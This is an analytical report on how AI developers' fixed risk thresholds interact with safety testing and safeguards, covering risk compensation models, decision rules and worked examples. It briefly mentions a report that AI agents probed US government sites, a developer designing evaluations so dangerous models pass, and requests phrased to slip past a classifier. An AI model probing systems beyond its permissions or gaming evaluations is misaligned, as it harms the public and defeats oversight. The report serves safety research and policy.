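# Better risk measurement versus better risk reduction under a fixed AI deployment threshold

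## Estimated risk, actual risk and the deployment threshold

Companies that build the most capable AI systems test each new system before release and judge whether the danger it poses is small enough to accept. Some safety research measures that danger more accurately, and some reduces it. If a company holds to a fixed limit on risk and deploys as much as the limit allows, the reduction in the public's risk can differ from what either kind of research achieves in the laboratory.

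Suppose a developer will accept at most a 1 per cent risk of serious harm from a system, and has money for either a better test or a better safeguard. Which one lowers the actual risk to people depends mostly on whether the developer's current estimate is right, and on what the developer does with the extra margin a safeguard creates below the 1 per cent limit.

Suppose a company is deciding whether to deploy a chatbot that writes software well enough to help a criminal break into a corporate network. The *actual risk* is the probability that deployment will lead to serious harm, such as someone using the chatbot to shut down a hospital's computers within a year, whether or not anyone knows that probability. The *estimated risk* is the figure or judgement about that probability that the company bases its decision on, such as the "about 1 per cent" in the safety team's report to management.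 The *deployment threshold* is the highest estimated risk at which the company will still deploy. It is *fixed* if it does not move when safety improves, for example if the company set it at 1 per cent last year and keeps it there after buying better safeguards.

*Measurement* changes the risk estimate without changing the system. The team might give the chatbot a series of practice break-ins and count how many it completes (an evaluation), or study the model's internal activity to learn why it acts as it does (interpretability). *Mitigation* lowers the actual risk of a given system in a given use. The team might add a classifier, a separate AI system that screens requests and blocks those asking for working attack code.

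The company can base its decision only on the estimate, because nobody can look up the actual risk. Watching what happens after release helps little. The chance of a year without an incident is 95 per cent if the actual risk is 5 per cent a year, and 99.5 per cent if it is 0.5 per cent, so one such year shifts the odds between those two figures by less than 5 per cent. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, accordingly define a risk threshold as a limit on *estimated* risk.

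Risk estimates can be far from the truth even when engineers know the technology well. Ammonia tanks are much better understood than large AI models, yet when eleven European teams each analysed the same ammonia storage facility between 1988 and 1990, their risk figures differed widely (Abrahamsson, 2000, *Treatment of Uncertainty in Risk Based Regulations and Standards for Risk Analysis*). Abrahamsson also cites work on road safety and the transport of dangerous goods in which differences in the inputs could change the result by several orders of magnitude.

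### What happens at the threshold

Call the threshold T. Actual risk always equals estimated risk multiplied by the ratio of actual to estimated risk; that is only arithmetic. It becomes informative when a developer keeps extending a deployment (more users, a more capable version, fewer restrictions) until the estimate reaches the limit. Estimated risk then equals T, and so:

actual risk = T × (actual risk ÷ estimated risk)

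If a developer correctly estimates how much a mitigation reduces risk, actual and estimated risk fall by the same factor, so the ratio of actual to estimated risk stays the same. When the developer then expands deployment until estimated risk reaches the threshold T again, actual risk returns to its old level. Correcting the risk estimate, however, changes the ratio. If the old estimate was too low, the ratio falls to 1, and the developer has to scale back deployment, which lowers actual risk to T.

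As a numerical example of this, suppose that a developer estimates risk at half its actual level and, for simplicity, that risk grows in proportion to use.

| Situation | Estimated risk | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point, at the 1 per cent threshold | 1% | 2% |
| A safeguard halves the risk; use unchanged | 0.5% | 1% |
| The developer then doubles use | 1% | 2% |
| Instead, a better test corrects the estimate; use unchanged | 2% | 2% |
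| The developer then halves use | 1% | 1% |

The analysis starts with a case of *optimistic error*, an estimate that is lower than the actual risk. The developer appears to stay within its own limit, and no one could tell from its records that people are bearing twice the risk it meant to accept.

Better measurement does not always reduce the actual risk. If the old estimate was too high, correcting it lets the developer deploy more, and the actual risk rises towards T. If the old estimate was already right, the new test confirms it and the actual risk does not change. A test can protect people only by changing a decision. The US National Academies' *Uncertainty and Variability*, a chapter on risk assessment for environmental regulators, makes the general point that the value of further research depends on how much it is expected to reduce uncertainty and on how that reduction leads to different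 decisions.

In the middle rows of the table, wider use cancels the safeguard's gain. This is *risk compensation*, which means using a system more dangerously because it has become safer. Compensation is full in the table, but it can also be partial or more than full, and economists have formally modeled which to expect. Much depends on whether the threshold is what limits deployment. When cost or weak demand limits it instead, the estimate stays below T, the developer doesn't use the extra room the safeguard creates, and the public gets the full reduction in risk.

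A safeguard can also disturb the ratio if the developer misjudges how well it works. For example, a developer might accurately estimate the risk at 1 per cent, install a safeguard that it believes halves the risk, and then double use. If the safeguard removes only a quarter of the risk, the estimate returns to 1 per cent but the actual risk rises to 1.5 per cent. Developers could plausibly make this mistake with machine unlearning, a family of methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that unlearning suppresses harmful abilities in most situations but that a determined user can easily bring them back. They warn that fragile mitigations can lead to deployment decisions that are not supported by a lasting reduction in risk.

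Risk estimates are probably more likely to be too low than too high, because the company that wants to deploy usually produces the estimate that determines whether it can. Koessler and colleagues count this among the main objections to risk thresholds, since a company can steer an uncertain and partly subjective estimate toward the result it wants. They suggest that regulators check the estimates or require companies to bring in outside assessors, both of which this report counts as risk measurement.

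### Three decision rules

In practice the estimate is a range, not the single number used so far, so "deploy if the risk is below 1 per cent" can mean three things.

- Under a central-estimate rule, the developer deploys if its best single guess is below the line.
- Under an upper-bound rule, the developer deploys only if the upper end of the plausible range is below the line.
- Under a *rule-out* rule, the developer assumes that the system is dangerous and deploys only once tests have shown that it is not.

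These have earlier counterparts in engineering. Abrahamsson summarises a scale by the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell that includes both "best estimates" and "plausible upper bounds". At its lowest level, an analyst merely identifies a hazard without estimating its probability, which can be enough to support a zero-risk policy. The US Environmental Protection Agency has long used upper bounds on the risk from substances that may cause cancer. According to the National Academies, the agency's assessors chose conservative assumptions to reach a plausible upper bound and set the lower bound at zero unless direct human evidence indicated otherwise.

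The effect of better measurement depends on the deployment rule. Suppose the developer's best guess is 0.8 per cent, with a plausible range from 0.3 to 3 per cent. The central-estimate rule permits deployment and the upper-bound rule forbids it. A better test then narrows the range to between 0.5 and 0.9 per cent without changing the best guess. This changes nothing under the central-estimate rule, but under the upper-bound rule the developer may now deploy, exposing people to a risk of perhaps 0.8 per cent from a system that posed none to them while it stayed in the laboratory. The rule is working as intended, but better measurement under a cautious rule will often lead to more deployment. This effect is strongest under a rule-out rule, which treats an inconclusive test as a reason to hold back and permits deployment only when there is evidence of safety.

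A *safety margin*, a gap left between the estimate and the threshold to allow for error, is a cruder way to get the same protection. A developer with a 1 per cent limit that stops expanding at an estimated 0.5 per cent has a twofold margin, so the actual risk stays within the limit unless it is more than twice the estimate. Koessler and colleagues think it prudent to use larger margins for more serious and irreversible harms. Ziosi and colleagues find that AI developers often leave out a safety margin.

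### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

The 1 per cent threshold is an idealisation. Aviation has a similar threshold, as US guidance puts the acceptable probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing at one in a billion per flight-hour. Most AI developers have no comparable figure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer's framework a score of 0 per cent on whether it states its risk tolerance in fully quantitative terms. That framework describes severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but attaches no probability to any specific risk.

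Developers instead use capability thresholds, which Koessler and colleagues distinguish from risk thresholds. A *risk threshold* sets the maximum acceptable risk, for instance that a system must not raise the likelihood of a certain amount of criminal damage by more than a set number of percentage points. A *capability threshold* is an ability, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon, that calls for extra safety measures once a model has it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) records that Anthropic's policy used capability thresholds to define acceptable risk.

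Capability thresholds serve as proxies for risk thresholds because the probability of a catastrophe is hard to estimate. There are few past incidents to count, so analysts have to rely on models and expert judgement. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their systems can do and how people use them, and governments, which know more about who might want to misuse them. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities would push risk past that point, and then make its day-to-day decisions mainly by testing for those capabilities.

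Two years on, the middle step is still very rough. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to translate companies' capability thresholds into expected harm. For each type of cyberattack, they multiply the expected number of attempts in a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the damage per success. They then subtract the same product for a world without AI assistance and scale the result by how openly the developer releases the model. The structure is sensible, but the attack volumes, success rates and release factors are their own illustrative assumptions, and the baseline they borrow for global cybercrime, about $500 billion a year, has a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They concluded that the evidence on biological weapons was too thin to support a numerical estimate.

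The relation between actual and estimated risk also applies to capability thresholds, though the estimate is harder to see. Whoever sets the threshold judges, at least implicitly, that a model below it is safe enough. That judgement can be wrong because the tests understate what the model can do, or because the capability is more dangerous in the world than the people who set the threshold assumed. If both happen, the errors multiply. Ziosi and colleagues stress the second problem, noting that capability thresholds often neglect outside factors, such as who the likely attackers are, that also determine how much harm a capability leads to.

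### Work that does both, and the benefits of deployment

Much safety work both measures and reduces risk. Suppose the developer in the table has overlooked a way of phrasing requests that gets past its classifier, and this flaw accounts for half of the actual 2 per cent risk. Testers find the flaw, which raises the estimate to 2 per cent, and engineers then repair it, which lowers both figures to 1 per cent. The actual risk has halved, but the estimate has only returned to its original 1 per cent, so the developer has no new room to expand and the reduction lasts.

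Monitoring is another mixed case. Ziosi and colleagues class it mainly as detection, because it lowers risk only if an alarm reliably leads someone to step in. Testing a model both with and without its safeguards, as *Mind the Mitigation Gap* recommends, helps distinguish risk measurement from risk reduction. A model may look safe only because it is not yet very capable, and the result would then be little evidence that the same safeguards would hold on a stronger successor.

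A mitigation can still be valuable under full compensation. In the table, the developer with the new safeguard ends at the same 2 per cent as before, but twice as many people use the system. If the benefits grow in proportion to use, the safeguard has halved the risk per unit of benefit. Experts convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) held that the benefits of advanced AI may in some cases outweigh certain increases in risk, but that those benefits remain difficult to estimate. The people who gain from wider deployment may not be the people it endangers, which is partly why Koessler and colleagues would prefer regulators, rather than companies, to set the threshold.

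## Trammell's model of a developer that turns safety gains into capability

How much of a safety gain remains after risk compensation depends on what the developer wants and what was constraining it. The best-known claim of such compensation is the economist Sam Peltzman's 1975 argument that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Many later studies, including some direct follow-ups, found little or no compensation, although they may have missed some if driving habits changed slowly.

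In *Notes on risk compensation* (2024), the economist Philip Trammell models how much capability a single AI developer would choose if it had no rivals and no regulator. The developer knows the risk exactly and acts rationally. Even so, in the version of the model Trammell considers most plausible, making the system safer raises the probability of a catastrophe, because the developer responds by choosing more capability. Trammell wanted to explain the logic, and said he did not know whether the effect is large or small for AI.

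### The developer's choice

The model has two main quantities. C stands for capability, meaning how capable the system is and how widely the developer deploys it. S stands for the amount of safety work behind it. Deployment either causes an existential catastrophe at once or turns out to be safe, and the probability of survival is:

P = e^(−C/S)

The probability of survival falls with capability (C), rises with safety work (S), and depends only on the ratio of the two. It is 0.90 when C is a tenth of S, 0.37 when they are equal, and unchanged if both double. At C = 0 survival is certain. When a reader pointed out that some useful AI applications pose no existential risk, Trammell answered that C = 0 marks the highest capability that carries no risk, so it can include some AI.

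The developer's utility is 0 if the catastrophe happens and C + k if it doesn't, where C is the system's capability and k is the value of life without the risky system. Trammell measures capability by its value to the developer, so one unit of C is whatever improvement adds one unit of utility. The constant k is positive if the developer would rather do without the system than die in a catastrophe, which is presumably the usual case, and zero if it considers the two equally bad.

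Other people have already done the safety work, so the developer takes S as given and chooses C to maximise its expected utility, e^(−C/S) × (C + k). A small increase in C raises the second factor by the proportion 1/(C + k) and lowers the first by the proportion 1/S. The developer keeps going while the gain exceeds the loss and stops when they are equal:

1/(C + k) = 1/S, so C = S − k

If S is less than k, the loss exceeds the gain from the start and the developer chooses C = 0. Otherwise, putting C = S − k into the survival formula gives:

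P = e^(−(S − k)/S) = e^(k/S − 1)

When k = 0, the exponent is −1 and survival is 0.37 whatever S is, because the developer fully offsets every safety improvement. When k is above 0, survival is 1 as long as S is at most k, because the developer doesn't deploy anything risky. Survival then falls to 0.61 at S = 2k and 0.47 at S = 4k, and approaches 0.37 as S grows further. Safety work raises survival only if k is negative, meaning the developer thinks life without the system is worse than the catastrophe.

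The developer's choice makes sense by its own standards. Its expected utility rises from k at S = k to about 1.2k at S = 2k and 1.9k at S = 4k, even as the chance of survival falls by more than half.

### Safety work as cheaper carrots

Trammell explains this result by comparing the developer to a shopper who buys carrots and potatoes. Suppose a government wants people to eat more carrots, so it pays for farming technology that makes them cheaper. The shopper will probably not buy fewer carrots, but she could buy either more or fewer potatoes. If the two vegetables are much the same to her, she switches to carrots and buys fewer potatoes. If she likes a certain ratio of carrot to potato in her stew, she spends some of the savings on extra potatoes.

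In the model, capability takes the place of carrots and survival the place of potatoes. The developer can get more capability only by giving up some chance of survival. Safety work, like the carrot-farming technology, reduces how much it has to give up for each unit of capability. The developer may respond by adding so much capability that its chance of survival ends up lower than it would have been without the safety work.

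For example, let k = 1 and let S rise from 2 to 4. The stopping rule sets C + k equal to S, so C + k doubles from 2 to 4. Because k stays at 1, C triples from 1 to 3, and survival falls from 0.61 to 0.47. With the extra safety work, survival would have risen to 0.78 if the developer had left C at 1, and would have stayed at 0.61 if it had doubled C.

Trammell sees something similar in the early history of flight. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now.

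The figure of 0.37 comes from the exponential survival formula, but full compensation can occur with other formulas too. Replying to a reader, Trammell tried P = 1 − C²/S, under which the first steps in capability carry almost no risk. A developer with k = 0 then chooses a survival probability of two thirds, again regardless of S. He also says that his results hold for P = S/(C + S), but they hold there only in a degenerate sense, because with k = 0 each extra unit of capability increases the developer's expected utility. The developer therefore never stops expanding, and survival tends to zero. The model gives a sensible answer only if risk rises steeply enough with capability to make the developer stop expanding.

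Compensation can also run from capability to safety. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* points out that capability research can enlarge a reasonable developer's safety budget when extra usefulness brings diminishing returns. Trammell's model omits this effect because his developer does no safety work of its own.

### The same developer with a fixed threshold

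Trammell's developer has no limit on risk and, with k = 0, accepts a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe. Suppose that it instead has a fixed deployment threshold of 1 per cent and expands until its estimated risk reaches it. If its estimate is correct, it chooses C so that:

1 − e^(−C/S) = 0.01, so C = −S × ln 0.99 ≈ 0.01005 × S

Doubling S doubles C, so C/S doesn't change and the risk stays at 1 per cent. Compensation is full, as it was for the optimising developer with k = 0, but here it can't be more than full. With a positive k, a developer that optimises within the threshold starts to increase C once S exceeds k. The risk reaches 1 per cent when S is about 1 per cent larger than k, and stays there. Without the threshold, the probability of survival would keep falling towards 0.37.

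Now suppose that the developer believes S is twice its true value. It applies the same rule to 2S and chooses C = −2S × ln 0.99. The true amount of safety work is still S, so actual survival is:

e^(−C/S) = e^(2 × ln 0.99) = 0.99² = 0.9801

The developer estimates the risk at 1 per cent, but the actual risk is 1.99 per cent. If the developer doubles its actual safety work and still overrates it by a factor of two, it also doubles C, and the actual risk stays at 1.99 per cent. Correcting the estimate lowers the actual risk to 1 per cent.

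*How to pace the US frontier*, by AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, proposes a fixed limit of this kind. For example, each frontier company might have to keep its existential risk below 1 per cent a month, as judged by outside assessors with the same access as employees. Because the limit is monthly, a company that runs a risk of exactly 1 per cent every month for 30 months accumulates a 26 per cent chance of catastrophe. AI Futures Project also expects companies to press the assessors to find their systems safe.

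*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company whose monthly risk must stay within a fixed ceiling. When its risk reaches the ceiling, the company slows down just enough to stay there and moves the freed computing power into safety research. More productive research lets the company advance sooner but doesn't change the permitted monthly risk. In Gan's main scenario, the final system would be about 57 times too dangerous for the ceiling without new safety knowledge. Reducing the danger enough to meet the ceiling takes at least 17.2 months, even with all computing power devoted to safety. If the research were half as productive, it would take over 34 months, longer than the 30 the scenario allows for development. Gan bases these figures on AI Futures Project's judgements, since nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe.

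### When the developer misjudges its own safety

In his basic model, Trammell assumes that the developer knows the true survival formula. When he relaxes this assumption, he finds that misjudging safety does not necessarily change whether safety work raises or lowers survival. If the developer always believes S is twice its true value, it chooses C = 2S − k instead of S − k, and survival is e^(k/S − 2). This is much lower than if it judged S correctly, but more safety work still reduces survival when k is positive and has no effect when k is zero.

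When k = 0 and the developer overestimates S by a factor of two, the probability of survival is 0.14, regardless of how much extra safety work is done. Telling the developer the true value of S raises the probability to 0.37.

Errors about how much each new piece of safety work achieves do change the amount of compensation. Trammell represents them with a developer that believes its safety is S^z when it is really S. If z = 2, the developer thinks safety has quadrupled when it has only doubled. If it has a 1 per cent threshold and starts with a correct estimate at S = 1, it quadruples C after one true doubling of S, and the actual risk rises to 1.99 per cent. After three doublings the actual risk is 7.7 per cent, while the developer's estimate is still 1 per cent. If z = ½, the developer underestimates the new work, and one doubling lowers the actual risk to 0.71 per cent.

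This is why Trammell recommends, other things equal, safety work whose effectiveness people underestimate. A reader drew the related conclusion that a project may do net harm if it seems to reduce risk by much more than it does, and that telling people about the difference is worthwhile.

Trammell limits safety work to mitigation, which excludes model evaluations. He suggests considering evaluations, or policies that cap capability, when developers would compensate heavily for safety work by raising capability. Evaluations help, he says, by informing decision-makers who underestimate the risk of a given level of capability. He warns that these alternatives "might backfire to some extent too", for different reasons that he doesn't list. One is that, under a fixed threshold, a developer that was overestimating its risk will raise capability when a test corrects the estimate. Another is that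 an imperfect test can clear some dangerous models along with the safe ones.

How much evaluations can do also depends on why developers take risks that safety researchers would not. A convincing test can settle a disagreement about how large the risk is, but it can't change how much the developer values life without the system. One reader doubted that the two groups want different things and thought they mainly disagree about the size of the risk. Trammell thought their preferences differ too, but agreed that the disagreement about risk could well matter more.

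### The limit on useful capability, and the lag

Trammell initially assumes that more capability is always worth having, which he calls a strong assumption. In practice, even a developer with no safety concerns would stop once further capability cost more than it brought in. The table sets that limit at C = 3, with k = 1. It compares the optimising developer with one that expands to a 1 per cent risk threshold, assuming both know the true risk.

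| Safety work S | Capability, no threshold | Survival, no threshold | Capability, 1 per cent threshold | Survival, 1 per cent threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.04 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.99 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| 600 | 3 | 0.995 | 3 | 0.995 |

The developer without a threshold reaches the limit at S = 4. After that it has no use for more capability, so further safety work raises survival. Trammell expects this U-shaped pattern to be typical, and aviation fits it. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further safety work greatly reduced the chance of a crash per flight. A strict threshold exposes people to far less risk for most of the table, but it also makes the developer go on turning safety into capability much longer, until S is about 300.

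Trammell thinks distance from this limit explains much of the difference in compensation between activities. In NASCAR stock-car racing, where the evidence for compensation seems especially strong, going slightly faster can greatly improve a driver's chance of winning. A reckless airline pilot could offer passengers little more than a few minutes saved and a slightly cheaper ticket. Heroin is his example at the other extreme. It causes fewer deaths than alcohol, largely because its dangers put people off, and he thinks that if it became exactly as safe as alcohol, it would probably cause more deaths than alcohol does now.

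The order of events also matters. In Trammell's main version, outsiders do the safety work and the developer then responds. If the developer first fixes its capability and outsiders add safety work afterwards, survival rises by the full amount. Real cases fall somewhere between these two, since a company may need months to train and release a more capable system, and people are safer in the meantime. This is one reason Trammell expects compensation to be only partial in most cases. Because the developer's response takes time, safety researchers who see no change in the month after publishing a paper have learned little about what developers will eventually do with it.

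Trammell therefore favours work in areas where developers are slow to respond. He also suggests greatly improving the safety of a medium-capability system that a company was going to deploy anyway, without doing the same for a more powerful system that it is holding back out of fear. He acknowledges that many researchers concentrate on the most powerful systems for other good reasons.

### Competing firms

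Competition can strengthen compensation, because a firm that uses a safety gain to build a more capable system may also overtake its rivals. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) models this interactively. A safety breakthrough lets every firm reach the same performance at lower risk, but each firm can also accept more risk to get ahead, and competition can cancel the whole benefit. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app with Trager, explains that small safety gains may not reduce risk at first. Larger gains do reduce it, once safety is so cheap that firms reach a performance boundary, where better performance would be prohibitively expensive. A breakthrough can increase total risk in the model, but only under restrictive assumptions, and Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice.

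Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful result about safety progress. In their model, two firms choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. There is no risk of disaster as long as neither firm's capability gets ahead of safety, so both firms can turn all safety progress into capability by advancing at the same rate as safety, and the risk stays at zero. Faster safety progress makes this outcome easier to sustain because a firm gives up less growth by keeping to that rate. But when risk rises in proportion to the firms' lead over safety, an all-out race can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

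### Whether developers are holding back

Safety work can backfire in Trammell's model only if fear of a catastrophe is keeping capability well below the level the developer would otherwise choose. A reader objected in the comments that developers were not showing such restraint and might never do so. If a company is already going as fast as it can, it can't respond to a safeguard by speeding up, so none of the safeguard's benefit is lost. The reader added that even among developers who do hold back, much of the danger comes from whichever one has the lowest estimate of the risk. Work that brings their estimates closer together would then help, and the reader thought a lot of technical safety research, not only evaluations, does this.

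Trammell largely agreed about the situation at the time. He guessed that developers weren't showing much restraint, so the condition mostly failed, but he thought there was a good chance this would change. If a future system offered enormous benefits and carried a large risk of catastrophe, its developer might stop far short of what it could build. A safety improvement would then lead to a much larger increase in capability. He also said that if most current safety work does act like evaluations, concern about risk compensation is a reason to keep it that way.

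His prediction of more restraint has partly come true. In August 2026 OpenAI was keeping many workloads paused until they met stricter security requirements, and in September it halted training of its latest models. Condon (2026), *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards. OpenAI thus announced in advance that better safeguards would lead to more capability, so the "pure gain" objection no longer fully holds for that company.

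The restraint was still limited. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing some models to selected partners first and slowing other releases, but neither was stopping. In Trammell's model, a company more than fully compensates for safety gains, so that total risk rises, only if there is a large gap between what it builds and what it would build if safety were no concern. Nobody has measured that gap. The pauses show that it is no longer zero, which makes partial compensation likely, but they are weak evidence that safety work now increases total risk.

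Trammell's model doesn't include time, so it leaves out one way a pause can reduce risk. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, treats safety progress, risk evaluation and restraint as separate factors, and argues that restraint matters because safety progress takes time. A company that waits for S to rise before it increases C is safer than one that increases C first. But Carlsmith notes that a company slowing down alone has only as much time as its lead over its rivals gives it. If its rivals don't slow down and every company adopts the same new safeguard, the cautious company may use it to resume development, while the risk from a rival that was already going as fast as it could falls by the full amount.

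## One hundred hypothetical models tested against a one per cent threshold

Trammell's developer knows how its system's risk depends on capability and safety work, but real developers have to find out how risky a system is, usually with tests that are sometimes wrong. A hypothetical case can show how these errors affect deployment.

Suppose a developer has 100 finished AI models. Some are *safe*, each with a 0.2 per cent risk of causing a serious accident once deployed, and the rest are *dangerous*, each with a 5 per cent risk. The developer knows how many of each kind it has, but not which is which. It deploys a model if the model's average risk, given everything the developer knows, is at most 1 per cent, which is a central-estimate rule with a fixed threshold. The developer can also run a test of accuracy q, which correctly classifies either kind of model with probability q. A test with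 90 per cent accuracy passes nine in ten safe models and one in ten dangerous ones.

*Expected accidents* are the sum of the deployed models' actual risks, so 50 models at 0.68 per cent each give 0.34. The number of models released also matters, because deploying none always gives zero expected accidents.

The average risk in a group of models is exactly 1 per cent when one in six is dangerous, because 0.2 + 4.8/6 = 1. The developer will deploy any group in which it believes no more than one in six models is dangerous.

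### Half dangerous, or one in ten

In mix A, 50 of the 100 models are dangerous. An untested model has an average risk of 2.6 per cent, so the developer deploys nothing.

A test that is 80 per cent accurate passes 40 safe models and 10 dangerous ones. The average risk among these models is 1.16 per cent, less than half the average before testing but still above the 1 per cent threshold, so the developer deploys none of them. A 90 per cent accurate test passes 45 safe models and 5 dangerous ones, with an average risk of 0.68 per cent. The developer deploys all 50, and the expected number of accidents is 0.34. With a 99 per cent accurate test, the developer still deploys about 50 models, but the expected number of accidents falls to 0.124.

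In mix A, the developer starts releasing models when the test's accuracy, q, reaches five sixths (0.833). Half the models pass at any accuracy, and the dangerous share among them is 1 − q, so at this point one in six is dangerous and the developer releases 50 models at exactly 1 per cent risk each. Expected accidents jump from 0 to a peak of 0.5, then fall in a straight line (2.5 − 2.4q) to 0.1 for a perfect test. Improving the test from 80 to 90 per cent accuracy therefore exposes people to a risk they did not face before, and a further improvement to 99 per cent removes nearly two thirds of that risk.

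In mix B only 10 of the 100 models are dangerous. Without testing, their average risk is 0.68 per cent, which is below the threshold, so the developer deploys all 100 and expects 0.68 accidents. A test that is 90 per cent accurate passes 81 safe models and 1 dangerous one. The 18 that fail, 9 safe and 9 dangerous, have an average risk of 2.6 per cent, so the developer does not deploy them. Deploying only the 82 that pass reduces expected accidents to 0.21.

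| Test accuracy | Mix A: models released | Mix A: expected accidents | Mix B: models released | Mix B: expected accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0.68 |
| 60% | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0.68 |
| 80% | 0 | 0 | 74 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 50 | 0.34 | 82 | 0.21 |
| 99% | 50 | 0.12 | 89 | 0.18 |
| 100% | 50 | 0.10 | 90 | 0.18 |

The 60 per cent test is useless in mix B too, because the models that fail it have an average risk of 0.89 per cent, which is below the threshold, so the developer deploys them anyway. A failure starts to change the developer's decision when the test is about 64 per cent accurate. Above that level, a more accurate test mostly lets the developer deploy safe models that a less accurate one would have rejected.

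Doctors face the same problem when they decide whether to test a patient before treatment. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) explains a method from Pauker and Kassirer in which a test is useful only if the prior probability of disease lies within a band. Below the band, a doctor would not treat even after a positive result, and above it she would treat even after a negative one. For one tuberculosis test, the band runs from about 8 to 97 per cent for a stable hospital patient with HIV, but from 0.08 to 23 per cent for an unstable one, because doctors will treat an unstable patient on much weaker evidence.

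Passing a test that is 90 per cent accurate divides the odds that a model is dangerous by nine, and failing it multiplies them by nine. The limit of one in six corresponds to odds of 1 to 5, so the test can change a decision only if between 2.2 and 64.3 per cent of the models are dangerous. This range is the developer's band, and both mixes lie inside it.

The factor of nine depends on how differently the two kinds of model perform on the test. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares this case with a procedure that elicits harm from 90 per cent of unsafe models but also from 85 per cent of safe ones. That procedure catches the same share of unsafe models, but a clean result from it is only weak evidence of safety. In mix A, 5 dangerous models and 7 or 8 safe ones would pass such a test, and the developer would release none of them.

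Ordinary benchmarks can be even weaker. Kaur considers using 520 prompts to distinguish a model that misbehaves once in 1,000 prompts from one that misbehaves half as often. A clean run, with no misbehaviour, multiplies the odds that the model is the worse one by only 0.77. If this difference in rates were the only detectable difference between the two kinds of model in mix A, the developer would need about 3,200 clean prompts per model before it could release any.

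### Estimates after a test average to the estimate before it

The two mixes are instances of a general result. Let r be the average risk before the test. A share p of the models pass, with average risk a, and the rest fail, with average risk b. Running the test does not alter any of the models, so their risks add up to the same total before and after:

p × a + (1 − p) × b = r

With the 90 per cent test, the weighted average is 0.5 × 0.68 + 0.5 × 4.52 = 2.6 in mix A and 0.82 × 0.26 + 0.18 × 2.6 = 0.68 in mix B. The same calculation works for a test with any number of possible results.

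The estimates a test could produce average to r, so they can't all be below r or all above it. Under a central-estimate rule, the developer withholds the models by default if r is over the threshold. At least one test result must then leave the estimate over the threshold, so testing can lead the developer to release some of the models but never all of them, and it can only add expected accidents. If r is within the threshold, the developer deploys by default. At least one result must then leave the estimate within the threshold, so testing can lead the developer to withhold some of the models but never all of them, and it can only remove expected accidents.

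That is consistent with the last rows of the table, where a sharper test makes mix A safer, because by then the developer is already deploying the models that passed. A 99 per cent test amounts to a 90 per cent test plus further information. That information can only lead the developer to withhold some of the 50 models it would already release, or to release some of the 50 it would otherwise withhold.

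The averaging result is standard probability theory. In *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*, Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025) work through a case in which an analyst gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.84 before making one more observation. The observation has an 80 per cent chance of raising the probability to 0.90 and a 20 per cent chance of lowering it to 0.60, so the expected probability afterwards is still 0.84. If the analyst could foresee that the next result would raise her estimate on average, she should have raised it already.

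The essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* illustrates the opposite mistake with the witch trials that the confessor Friedrich Spee observed. If an accused woman ran away, her accusers took it as proof of guilt, and if she stayed, they said the devil had prevented her escape. A safety team would make the same mistake if it counted every pass as evidence that a model was safe and blamed every failure on the test.

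The result applies to the developer's own estimate, and it describes actual risk only if the developer is right about the mix and about the test. An outsider who knows that a developer underrates its risk can predict that a good test will push the estimate up, even though the developer can't. The direction of the effect also depends on the mix, and nobody has counted what share of advanced AI models is dangerous. The same reasoning applies to a developer with a single new model, whose own doubt about that model takes the place of the mix. If two developers disagree about the model before testing, the same test can therefore lead one to gain permission to deploy and the other to lose it.

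A developer whose models would otherwise not be deployed can only gain from testing, so it has a reason to choose the test carefully. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyses a prosecutor who must report the full results of an investigation but can choose how to investigate. The judge convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, and 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. An investigation that always finds the truth leads to conviction 30 per cent of the time. The prosecutor's best investigation incriminates all of the guilty and three in seven of the innocent, so the judge convicts 60 per cent of the time, even though he knows how the investigation was designed.

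Suppose that in mix A a regulator enforces the 1 per cent rule and the developer designs the test. The best design for the developer passes all 50 safe models and 10 of the dangerous ones. The developer hides nothing, and the regulator correctly estimates that the 60 models have an average risk of exactly 1 per cent, so it has to allow them. Expected accidents are 0.6. With a perfect test, only the 50 safe models would be released, and expected accidents would be 0.1.

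Releasing more models is also a legitimate aim of measurement. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls for better quantitative risk assessment partly to reduce the need for large safety margins. Under an upper-bound rule, better measurement leads to more releases even more readily.

### Reducing the risk of the same models

Now suppose the developer has no test but can apply a safeguard that cuts every model's risk by the same known factor.

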